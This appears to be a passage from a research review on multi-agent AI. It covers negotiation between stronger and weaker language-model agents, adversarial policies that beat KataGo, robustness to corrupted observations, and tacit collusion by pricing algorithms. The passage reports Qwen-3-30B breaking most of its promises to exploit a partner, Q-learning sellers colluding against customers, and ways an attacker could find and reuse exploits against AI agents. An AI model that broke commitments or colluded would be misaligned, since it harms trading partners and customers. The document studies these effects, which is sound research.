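Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in 480 negotiations. Only the buyer knows whether demand for a product is high or low. The buyer and seller have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. The table shows the buyer's average share of the gains, including pairs of identical models for comparison.

| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
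|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini buys | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 buys | 52.3% | 37.9% |

When both agents start as GPT-5-mini, upgrading only the buyer raises the buyer's share by about 10 points, upgrading only the seller lowers it by about 7, and upgrading both lowers it by 4. Unequal pairs captured about as much of the total available gains as identical pairs (96.8% versus 96.1%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

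These totals leave out the cost of delay. GPT-5.2 got better terms as a seller by holding out longer, for 2.46 rounds on average compared with 2.03 for GPT-5-mini, so counting delay would show some loss. Patience also mattered more than the choice of model. In these pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the prompt made delay costly for the buyer to about 67% when it made delay costly for the seller.

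When the models came from different companies, being more capable did not guarantee a larger share of the gains. Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, each the strongest of its company's models in the experiment. All 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement, but Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the gains when it sold to the others, while Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9%. Pairs also captured less of the available gains when Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2 (91.9%) than when GPT-5.2 sold to Qwen3-Max (more than 98%). Two copies of Qwen3-Max had captured 98.7%, so testing the model with itself would not have revealed its weakness as a seller.

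*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with larger differences in ability, had language models haggle over real cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. The table compares 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model.

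| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers. Zhu and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 earned about 14% less as a seller, but that figure is the drop in what buyers paid, so its profit must have fallen by a larger percentage. If goods that sell for $100 cost the seller $75, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $25 to $11. The average payment is also over $1 million, so the most expensive properties dominate the last column.

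Some of the losses came from simple mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Some weaker buyers told the seller their budget despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary, and then paid more than the retail price. The experiment had no human customers, so it couldn't test whether anyone would notice a bad deal.

A test at one price may also give a wrong estimate of how far behind the weaker agent is. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) compared five models and found that the buyer's share for OpenAI's o3 stayed between 44% and 50% from the cheapest items to the most expensive. The weaker models' shares varied more with price.

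### Whether the losing side notices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and possessions. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded without human intervention. The company ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference or which run's trades would be carried out.

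In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku (p = 0.001). Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average (p = 0.030) and bought it for $2.45 less (p = 0.015). These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

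A higher price only moves money from one colleague to another, but a missed deal can reduce the total gains. If Haiku users would otherwise have made the extra deals that Opus users made, the market lost nothing overall. If nobody else would have made them, the weaker agents reduced the total gains as well as dividing them less evenly.

The participants showed little sign of noticing the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time.

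The survey had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus. But participants also had a better chance of noticing a difference than real customers would, because Anthropic showed them their results from all four runs, while a real customer who sold a bicycle for $38 would not see another run in which it sold for $65.

Telling agents to negotiate aggressively didn't clearly help either. Participants who gave this instruction were not significantly more likely to sell their items, and they didn't get significantly better prices after accounting for their higher asking prices.

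### When the weaker agent gains

A stronger agent can also make its weaker partner better off. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) paired GPT-4.1 with the weaker Qwen-3-30B in a board game where each player needs the other's resources to finish. When the players could write contracts that the game enforced automatically, GPT-4.1 raised its partner's score while lowering its own, and their joint score stayed high.

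Without contracts, the weaker model, Qwen-3-30B, came out ahead of GPT-4.1 by breaking its promises. It kept only 6% of its promises to pay for its partner's moves. When it went first, it accepted GPT-4.1's help until it could finish, then stopped cooperating. When it went second, it rejected trades that would have helped both models, and GPT-4.1 scored zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all of its promises to GPT-4.1, and the two scored about evenly. Qwen-3-30B broke promises just as often with copies of itself, so its behaviour probably had little to do with the gap in ability. Enforced contracts protected GPT-4.1, but its greater ability did not.

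### Losing to a weak Go player

Even a very large advantage in skill may not protect an agent from a weaker opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go. In this board game, two players place stones on a grid and can capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by searching for a best response to a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could predict KataGo's replies by querying its neural network. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead, by tricking it into passing too soon, which ended the game early. Training this adversary took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. A simple rule against passing too soon stopped the trick completely.

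They then trained a second adversary against the patched program. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

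Amateur human players can beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats the best humans. A rating based on normal games can't represent this circular result, because it gives each player a single level of skill.

Normal games measure average performance against the usual opponents, but worst-case loss depends on the single most damaging opponent. Suppose a position comes up in one of every 10,000 normal games, and a program always misjudges it and loses. This lowers the program's normal win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so ordinary testing will almost never reveal the flaw. But an opponent that can force the position in nine games out of ten will win at least 90% of the time.

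Self-play gives programs like KataGo little practice with positions that neither side would normally create. Further training can also introduce weaknesses. An attack that worked against KataGo's latest version also worked against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against an even earlier one.

Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. One player's win in Go is the other's loss, so the sum of the two players' results would stay constant here too.

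### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions to start a small share of its training games. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it used a variation of that attack to win 47% of games against the defended program, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more than a year of further training, along with two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds its judgements from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker won when the defended program examined 65,536 positions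 per move.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used some version of the ring. The nine-round defender learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but small changes in the ring's shape, which a human would handle easily, still fooled it. At a lower setting of 512 positions per move, another attacker won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo with a different trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason.

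The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack takes little computation. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The researchers suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if someone finds a way to produce them with less computation.

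### How much an attacker needs

A reasonable objection is that ordinary opponents don't play like this. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the ring before them. To find the exploit, they needed a frozen copy of KataGo, the ability to run its network on any position, and about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. By this argument, the Go results are evidence about deliberate attacks, and a firm whose agent meets only ordinary trading partners can worry about them less.

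However, using an attack is much easier than finding it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server without computer help. People have since used the strategy against several other Go programs. An attacker could therefore practise on a freely available model and then use the same strategy against a private one.

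Trading agents may also make the search easier. If thousands of customers use the same buyer model, a seller's agent can try different tactics on all of them and keep the ones that raise its profit. The seller's agent would need many more attempts than an attacker who can query the model's network directly, but each attempt would be a normal sale. The negotiation experiments above didn't let the stronger agents learn from repeated sales, so the results may understate what a weaker agent would lose over time.

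## When agents see less of their environment, or see it differently

A team can also fail when its members keep their abilities but their observations of their environment change. A camera may get dirty, an engineer may fit a sensor with a shorter range, or a software update may change the order of the readings. The task is the same, but the agents' policies now receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

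### From observation to action

A sensor fault changes the observation that an agent's policy uses to choose an action, but not the true state or the rules of the environment. When a warehouse robot misreads the position of a shelf, for example, the shelf doesn't move. The fault therefore does harm only if it changes some agent's action.

A fault may remove inputs, add random noise to them, hide distant objects, or move information to a part of the input where the policy doesn't use it. In the worst case, an adversary picks the false reading that does the most damage.

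One agent's error can spread to agents whose sensors work perfectly. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) uses a task in which agents must spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Suppose that agent A misjudges its position and heads for the landmark that agent B was about to cover. B now sees a teammate heading for the same landmark, which rarely happened in training. If B has learned to take whichever landmark is free, it switches and the team loses a few steps. If B has learned a fixed division of the landmarks, it keeps going, the two agents collide, and the landmark A was supposed to cover stays uncovered.

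Teammates that react to a disrupted agent can spread the disturbance. In the *StarCraft II* battles that Lee and colleagues studied, other units heal a disrupted unit or move to guard it, so a single bad action soon changes what several agents are doing.

A fault can also leave agents in a state they can't recover from, even after the fault is fixed. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a team's robustness during a disturbance and its resilience afterward. To measure resilience, it starts a new episode from the state the disturbance left the agents in, with everything working again. For example, a robot hand that drops an object because of a faulty sensor may handle objects perfectly once the sensor recovers, but may never have learned to pick one up from the floor.

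### Missing information and new formats

Agents can tolerate a large loss of information if they learned in training how to act without it. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning for Navigation via Structured State Abstraction* (Abdel-Aziz, Elbamby and colleagues, 2023) trained two agents to find a goal in a 15-by-15 grid with 25 obstacles. Each agent saw an 8-by-8 area around itself, and the two exchanged symbols whose meaning they worked out during training. In the test, each clear or blocked cell in view appeared as "unknown" with a probability of up to 60%. The agents had trained without this noise, but over 100 test episodes they did only slightly worse.

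This noise was fairly mild, despite the high percentage. It never hid the goal or made a blocked cell look clear. The agents had also encountered "unknown" cells in training, because they can't see behind obstacles. The result is good evidence that these agents can handle missing information, but it doesn't cover false information.

A change of format can do more damage even when it adds information. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested policies written as ordinary computer programs. A coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra wrote each program after reading the environment's source code. In four single-agent grid tasks, the programs succeeded every time with a 7-by-7 view. Their success rates fell to 0–1% with a 5-by-5 view and 0–11% with a view of the whole grid. The programs were reading the wrong parts of the input,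 so they usually failed even when they could see the whole grid.

The coding agent then revised each program once, without running it under the new conditions, and success returned to between 98.7% and 100%. The loss was therefore almost total with frozen programs but close to zero after adaptation.

A change in team size can also alter the format of each agent's input. A program for eight marines fighting nine in *StarCraft II* couldn't run in battles of other sizes because the number of units determines that format. After one revision fixed the format, the program could run in these battles, but its tactics didn't always suit them. It won 94% of battles between ten marines and eleven, but only 14% between five and six, and none between 27 and 30.

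Changing how far units can see doesn't change the format, so the old programs can still run. The table shows their win rates in three battles. Stalkers shoot from a distance and Zealots fight at close range. The last column shows results for QMIX, the training method from the earlier *StarCraft II* experiments, apparently with separate training for each sight range.

| Battle | Range 9 (original) | Range 15 | Range 5 | Range 5, after one revision | QMIX at range 5 |
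|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 96.3% | 83.7% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 100% | 100% | 5.7% | 34.0% | 31.0% |
| 8 marines against 9 marines | 85.3% | 97.7% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 95.3% |

The second battle shows how a team can depend on its members seeing the same things. Each Zealot ranks the enemy Stalkers in view by distance and remaining health, then attacks the first on its list. The Zealots exchange no messages, but they often converge on one target because they see much the same enemies. With a shorter sight range, Zealots in different places may see different enemies, and the same rule can then send them to different targets.

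The QMIX result suggests that a team can win the marines' battle with the shorter range. The program had come to depend on information it didn't strictly need, and a single revision didn't remove this dependence. When the marines' range grew to 15, revision actually lowered the program's win rate, from 97.7% to 71.3%.

### Why seeing less in training can help

An agent can't learn to depend on information it never receives. Suppose a robot has a wheeled base and an arm, each with its own controller. During training, the arm always stretches out as the robot nears its target, so a base that observes the arm can learn to slow down when the arm stretches. If the arm later jams, the base may drive past the target. A base that observes only its own position and the target's has to learn to stop based on the distance between them.

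Zhao, Rantala and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning*, compared three designs for controlling a robot with a base and an arm: a single controller that observed everything, separate controllers for the base and arm that both observed everything, and separate controllers that each observed only local information. After training in simulation, each design had to move the end of the real robot's arm to three target points.

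With everything working, the single controller came closest to the targets, and the local controllers did nearly as well. When the researchers disabled the arm, the local controllers came closest, while the two controllers with full observation moved away from the target in all three trials. When the researchers also shifted the arm's starting position, the local controllers again did best, and the single controller failed to settle near the target in some trials. Tests in another simulator, with ten runs for each target, gave a similar ranking.

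In these tests, the arm lost an ability, and the change reached the base through its view of the arm. No sensor failed, so the experiment doesn't show that local controllers tolerate errors in the readings they use. Seeing less also can't be the whole explanation, because the single controller and the two fully informed controllers had the same information but behaved differently when the arm failed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that two networks with full inputs need more training data.

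They also offer a theorem about how far a disturbance can travel. Imagine a network of agents in which each agent chooses its actions from its own state, and only its direct neighbours can affect its next state. A mistake then travels at most one link per step. If nothing has changed within k links of an agent, its rewards stay the same until step k + 1, so the agent's total discounted loss is at most

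r × γᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

where r is the highest reward per step and γ is the discount factor. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10 in total. The limit on its loss is 5.3 for k = 5 and 1.1 for k = 20. If every agent observed the full state, one mistake could change every agent's next action, and distance would give no protection.

Zhao and colleagues state this limit for the whole team's reward, but their proof doesn't support that. It applies the limit to every agent, including those right next to the disturbance, which may lose much more. The argument is sound only for distant agents. The limit also does little to explain the robot experiment, because the base and arm are direct neighbours, so k = 0 and the limit is 9 out of a possible 10.

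Local observation reduces a team's performance only slightly when each agent's surroundings contain what it needs to predict its rewards and its next observation. In one of the study's tasks, each agent saw its two, four, six or eight nearest neighbours, and in another it saw to a distance of 7, 10 or 14. Teams trained separately for each setting performed about equally well.

What agents leave out of their view still matters. Abdel-Aziz and colleagues' agents simplify their view by merging neighbouring cells. Those that always merged cells to the same coarse level failed to learn good policies, but those that learned which cells to merge in each situation did better than agents that saw every cell.

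### Hiding the opponent

An experiment with two competing agents shows that seeing less can both help and hurt an agent. In *You Shall Not Pass*, one of the games in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), a simulated humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while an opponent tries to stop it. The researchers used a best-response search to train a new opponent against the runner, with less than 3% as many time steps as the runner had trained for.

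The new opponent never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually failed to reach the line. The researchers then hid the opponent from the runner by fixing the opponent's position in the runner's observations at a typical starting value. The table shows how often the runner won.

| Opponent | Runner sees the opponent | Runner doesn't see the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53% | 22% |
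| Trained to exploit the runner | 14% | 99% |

The opponent used its own body to create observations that made the runner act badly, without any tampering with the runner's sensors. Hiding these observations restored the runner's play. Unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to make the runner fail, since opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games against the normal runner.

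Hiding the opponent lowers the runner's win rate by 31 percentage points against a normal opponent and raises it by 85 points against the exploiting one. It therefore improves the runner's overall win rate only if more than about 27% of opponents are of the exploiting kind. This estimate assumes the attacker doesn't adapt. When Gleave and colleagues gave the runner extra training against the exploiting opponent, a second attack produced a new opponent that physically got in the way. A runner that can't see its opponent may also have trouble with this new opponent.

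### A theory of worst-case observations

The standard partially observable game has fixed observation probabilities, so it can describe random noise but not an adversary that adapts false observations to the agents' policies. Han, Su and colleagues model this case as a state-adversarial Markov game.

All agents share one reward, and each agent has its own adversary. Each adversary observes the true state and shows its agent a state from a permitted set, which always includes the true one. For a physical sensor, the set might contain every state within the sensor's margin of error. The adversary can't change the true state or the reward directly, so it can affect them only through the agent's choice of action.

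Let π be the agents' joint policy, χ the adversaries' joint policy, and V(π, χ, s) the total discounted reward that the team expects when it starts in state s. The worst-case value of π from that state is

V_worst(π, s) = the minimum of V(π, χ, s) over all χ

A robust agent policy maximises the average of these values over the possible starting states, weighted by how likely each one is:

Σ Pr(s) × V_worst(π, s)

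Han, Su and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. There may not be a single policy that meets the stronger requirement of having the best worst-case value from every starting state.

Suppose two robots have one step to fetch crates, which are in the left aisle 70% of the time and in the right aisle otherwise. The team earns half a point for each robot that goes to the correct aisle. The adversaries can make the robots see the crates in either aisle, wherever the crates really are. If both robots always go left, they are guaranteed 1 point when the crates are on the left and get nothing when they are on the right, and the reverse is true if they always go right. No policy guarantees 1 point in both cases, so no policy is best from both starting states. The robust agent policy is to always go left, which earns 0.7 points on average.

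An equilibrium that holds from every starting state may not exist either. If a robot might see the same signal in both starting states, it should go left in one and right in the other, but it can't do both in response to the same signal. If the signals always differ, the robots can learn their meaning and go to the correct aisle, but then the adversaries do better by swapping the signals. So no combination of policies is stable from both starting states. The robust agent policy avoids this problem by weighing the starting states against each other.

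This protection has a price. The table compares the robust policy with the obvious alternative.

| Policy | Correct sensors | Each sensor wrong 10% of the time | Worst-case sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go where the crates appear to be | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Always go left | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The robust policy ignores the sensors because the adversaries can make them show anything. A developer who expected only occasional random faults would do better to trust the sensors. If the sensors were either correct or entirely under an adversary's control, ignoring them would earn more than trusting them only when the adversary had control more than 30% of the time. Limiting the adversary to small errors reduces the conflict, since the robots can still use any information that small errors can't hide.

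### Random and worst-case errors in trained teams

Han, Su and colleagues used this theory to design RMA3C, a training method in which agents learn alongside adversaries that disturb their observations. They compared it with three existing methods, including M3DDPG, which prepares agents for hostile partners but not for false observations. Agents using the existing methods apparently also trained with disturbed observations before being tested with them. The table gives average scores in the landmark task, where numbers closer to zero are better.

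| Training method | No disturbance | Random noise | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −388.6 | −487.7 | −537.6 |
| M3DDPG | −390.9 | −479.0 | −515.9 |
| MAPPO | −381.7 | −523.8 | −572.4 |
| RMA3C | – | −390.2 | −400.8 |

For the three existing methods, the trained adversary did 1.3 to 1.5 times as much damage as random noise. The difference was much larger in the humanoid game, where random opponents almost never won and the trained one usually did. Testing with random noise alone can therefore miss anything from a modest extra loss to a near-total failure.

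The comparison probably favours RMA3C, because the adversary in the last column came from RMA3C's own training and its agents had practised against adversaries of this kind. A new adversary trained against the finished team might do more damage. The main comparison also gives no undisturbed score for RMA3C, so it doesn't show how much the protection lowers performance when there is no disturbance.

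Li and colleagues examined a wider range of disturbances in 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids. They disturbed observations with random noise, errors calculated to cause immediate harm, and errors from a trained adversary. Each disturbance affected either all agents slightly or one agent twice as strongly. They also disturbed the agents' actions and the environment.

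A team's robustness to one kind of disturbance was a poor predictor of its robustness to another. A team might withstand disturbed actions but fail when its observations were wrong, or withstand small errors in every agent but not a larger error in one. Performance without any disturbance was a good predictor of how well a team would cope only when the disturbance was mild.

Which training method is more robust also depends on the test. Li and colleagues found that MAPPO generally coped better than MADDPG with observation errors, but in the landmark task, MAPPO lost more performance than MADDPG under both kinds of disturbance. Developers therefore can't assume that the more robust method on one set of tasks will also be more robust on others.

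### What robust training costs

Li and colleagues found that many teams can improve both performance and robustness, without the trade-off seen in the crate example. They adjusted ordinary training settings, such as how fast the networks learn, and chose the best combination for each task. Average performance rose by 52.6% without disturbance and by 34.8% with it. The same settings also helped ERNIE, a method designed for robust training, with gains of 89.4% and 65.8% respectively.

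These gains are measured against default settings, which may have been poor choices for the tasks. The researchers also chose the settings that produced the gains partly for their scores under disturbance, so the gains are probably larger than a developer would get on a new task. A team that already performs as well as it can may still have to trade undisturbed performance against performance under disturbance. In one example, settings that maximised undisturbed performance made the team much less robust.

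Lee and colleagues' training against disrupted actions didn't lower their teams' win rate in undisturbed battles, but protecting teams against false observations still might. An agent can retry a failed action using what it observed, but it may be unable to detect that an observation is false.

One of Li and colleagues' remedies needs no new training method. A team's robustness can keep changing after its undisturbed score has levelled off, so the final version isn't necessarily the best one to deploy. They instead saved the version with the best combined score for undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience, which did significantly better than the final version. This requires extra disturbance tests during training.

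## When agents can see more or less of one another

Teammates observe each other to coordinate, but self-interested agents also need to find out whether the others are cheating. In a mixed-motive task, agents often cooperate because a defector would later lose more than it gains now. This deters defection only if the other agents can detect it. Cooperation can therefore collapse when agents see less of one another, even if their abilities, their task and their view of the rest of the world stay the same.

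### How much noise cooperation can withstand

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, they average 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector averages 5 and its partner 0. Individual scores vary too much to reveal the partner's choice. Both agents discount future points by a factor of d per round.

After each round, both agents see the same signal, such as a line in a shared log. The signal is bad with probability e if both cooperated and with probability q if one defected. The agents cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect forever.

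Let V be each agent's average payoff per round, with later rounds counting for less. The first round contributes 3 points with a weight of 1 − d. All later rounds have a combined weight of d, and they average V after a good signal and 1 after a bad one, so

V = 3(1 − d) + d((1 − e)V + e)

which gives

V = 1 + 2(1 − d) / (1 − d(1 − e))

Defecting once earns an extra 2 points immediately but raises the probability of a bad signal from e to q. A bad signal lowers the average for all later rounds from V to 1. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

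d(q − e)(V − 1) ≥ 2(1 − d)

Substituting for V turns this into a simpler condition:

d(1 + q − 2e) ≥ 1

If the agents see each other's actions perfectly, then e = 0 and q = 1, so cooperation is stable whenever d is at least 0.5. The table shows the effect of false alarms when d = 0.9 and q = 0.3. The frozen loss is how far W, the two agents' combined average, falls below 6, its value without false alarms.

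| Probability of a false alarm (e) | d(1 + q − 2e) | Each agent's average under the old strategy | Frozen loss | Is cooperation stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 | 3.00 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 1.08 | 2.38 | 1.24 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 2.05 | 1.89 | No |

At e = 0.05, neither agent ever defects first, but a false alarm eventually ends their cooperation. Neither agent gains if it alone abandons the strategy, so if they keep it, the adapted loss is also 1.24. At e = 0.10, each agent does better by defecting from the start. If both learn to do this, W falls to 2 and the adapted loss is 4, about twice the frozen loss.

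A frozen test can also miss the problem completely. Suppose e stays at 0.05 but q falls from 0.3 to 0.2, perhaps because an upgrade makes the agents better at hiding defection. While both agents cooperate, q has no effect on their payoffs, so its fall adds nothing to the frozen loss. But d(1 + q − 2e) drops from 1.08 to 0.99, so cooperation is no longer stable. If both agents learn to defect, W falls from 4.76 to 2.

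### Price wars that nobody started

Economists developed much of this theory to explain cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel that faces uncertain demand. Each firm chooses its own output and sees the market price, but not the other firms' output. A low price could mean that another firm secretly produced too much or that demand was weak. The firms limit output while the price stays above a threshold. If the price falls below the threshold, they compete for several periods and then cooperate again.

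This strategy makes cheating unprofitable, so only weak demand sets off the price wars. The firms know that nobody cheated, but they still have to fight the price wars, because cheating would be safe if they ignored low prices.

Ending the punishment after a fixed number of rounds reduces the damage from false alarms. In the example with e = 0.05, the shortest punishment that still deters defection lasts 8 rounds, and it raises each agent's average from 2.38 to 2.59. Limiting the punishment matters even more to a tester who counts all rounds equally. With permanent punishment, cooperation has a 36% chance of surviving 20 rounds and an 8% chance of surviving 50. With 8-round punishments, the agents cooperate in about 71% of rounds over the long run. Shorter punishments can't help at e = 0.10, where even permanent punishment is too weak to deter defection.

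A milder punishment can also be the wrong choice when some signals are more suspicious than others. The economist David Pearce explained in 1992 that punishing a wider range of signals less severely generally makes the group worse off, because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad (quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986*, 2010).

Suppose some of the bad signals in the example are very bad, and these appear with probability 0.01 if both agents cooperate and 0.15 if one defects. The agents could ignore all other signals and defect forever after a very bad one. This still deters defection, and each agent averages 2.83, more than the 2.59 it gets when every bad signal leads to 8 rounds of punishment. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, proved that some of the best symmetric equilibria in Green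 and Porter's model are similarly simple. The firms use only two production levels, and two sets of prices determine which one comes next.

### Knowing who defected

Punishing everyone wastes some of the group's payoff, no matter how patient the agents are. At e = 0.05 and q = 0.3, a defection raises the chance of punishment by 0.25, so the punishment must take at least 8 points from each agent to cancel out a gain of 2. Agents who never defect still trigger it in 5% of cooperative rounds, so they each lose at least 0.4 points per round on average and can't average more than 2.6.

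*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows when a group can avoid this waste. A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. This version covers noisy public signals, provided they carry enough statistical information about who defected. The group can then shift future payoffs from the likely defector to the others, instead of making everyone worse off. As d approaches 1, the waste shrinks towards zero. A log that identifies likely defectors can therefore support more cooperation than an equally noisy log that records only that something went wrong.

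Cooperation is harder to sustain when each agent gets its own private signal. Suppose false alarms reach agents A and B independently, and A sees a bad signal. If both agents are following the strategy, B must have cooperated, so A should conclude that its signal was a false alarm. There is only a 5% chance that B saw one too, so B will probably keep cooperating. A then does better to cooperate as well, because defecting would risk provoking B to punish it. But if A ignores bad signals, B can defect without being punished.

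With a public signal, this problem doesn't arise, because both agents know that the other is about to start punishing. The known strategies for private signals are more complicated and often require agents to randomise their choices. Agents can also make their signals public by sharing what they saw, if they have a reason to report honestly. Members of one cartel, for example, hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports. For language-model agents, a shared record of actions would also make signals public, whereas separate notes leave each agent with only its own version of events.

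### Algorithms that learn to fight price wars

Collusion among pricing algorithms is the best-studied example of artificial agents cooperating through threats. Much of this research uses Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps updating an estimate of how much each action will earn in the long run. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues placed Q-learning sellers in an environment adapted from Green and Porter's model. The sellers couldn't communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they learned to collude if they had enough time to finish training.

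The sellers behaved much as the theory predicts. In the 2020 draft of the study by Calvano and colleagues, low prices set off price wars that were harshest at first and then faded. The sellers had learned by trial and error to punish low prices for a while and then forgive. Because weak demand could also start a price war, they sometimes fought one when no one had cheated.

High prices don't always depend on punishment, though. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, which sellers sustain through rewards and punishments, from spurious collusion, in which algorithms fail to discover that undercutting rivals would pay. In its model, prices lock in once the sellers stop experimenting, and they never learn the value of undercutting.

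Hiding rivals' actions threatens genuine collusion because sellers can no longer tell when to punish. It should matter much less for spurious collusion, but better learning would break that kind, because a seller that discovers it can profit by undercutting will do so unless it also learns to expect retaliation. The price wars in Calvano and colleagues' experiment are evidence of genuine collusion.

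Other results suggest that some collusion depends on poor learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes Q-learning sellers that stopped colluding when they tried enough random prices. Research summarised in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) found much less collusion among algorithms that had minimal information and knew that customers buy less when prices rise. The survey also reports little evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing, so these experiments are more useful for testing the theory than for estimating how common algorithmic collusion is.

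### When information about demand breaks an agreement

A seller's information about demand is an observation of the world, but it affects both the seller's temptation to undercut its rivals and how it interprets their prices. Suppose two sellers agree to keep prices high and evenly split a profit of 16 when demand is high and 8 when it is low, with high and low demand equally likely. A seller that slightly undercuts its rival takes the whole profit, gaining an extra 8 when demand is high or 4 when it is low. If the punishment would cost it 7 in future profits, a seller that can see demand will undercut whenever demand is high. A seller that can't see demand expects to gain only 6, so it keeps to the agreement.

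Hiding some information can therefore help sellers collude, much as noise helped Barfuss and Mann's learners reach mutual cooperation. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Sugaya and Wolitzky. In their model of collusion, if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the best rule is to reveal the exact level of demand when it is low, and otherwise to reveal only that it is above a cut-off.

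*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) tested how Q-learning sellers respond to information about demand. When both sellers could observe demand, they kept colluding by charging less when demand was high, which reduced the incentive to undercut, and more when it was low.

When only one seller could observe demand, the sellers' collusion collapsed. The informed seller cut its price in good times. Both sellers could still see each other's prices, but the uninformed one couldn't tell why the price was low and treated the cut as cheating. The resulting price wars left prices low regardless of demand, which benefited customers. Giving both sellers better data would have preserved their collusion.

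### Language models that watch each other's prices

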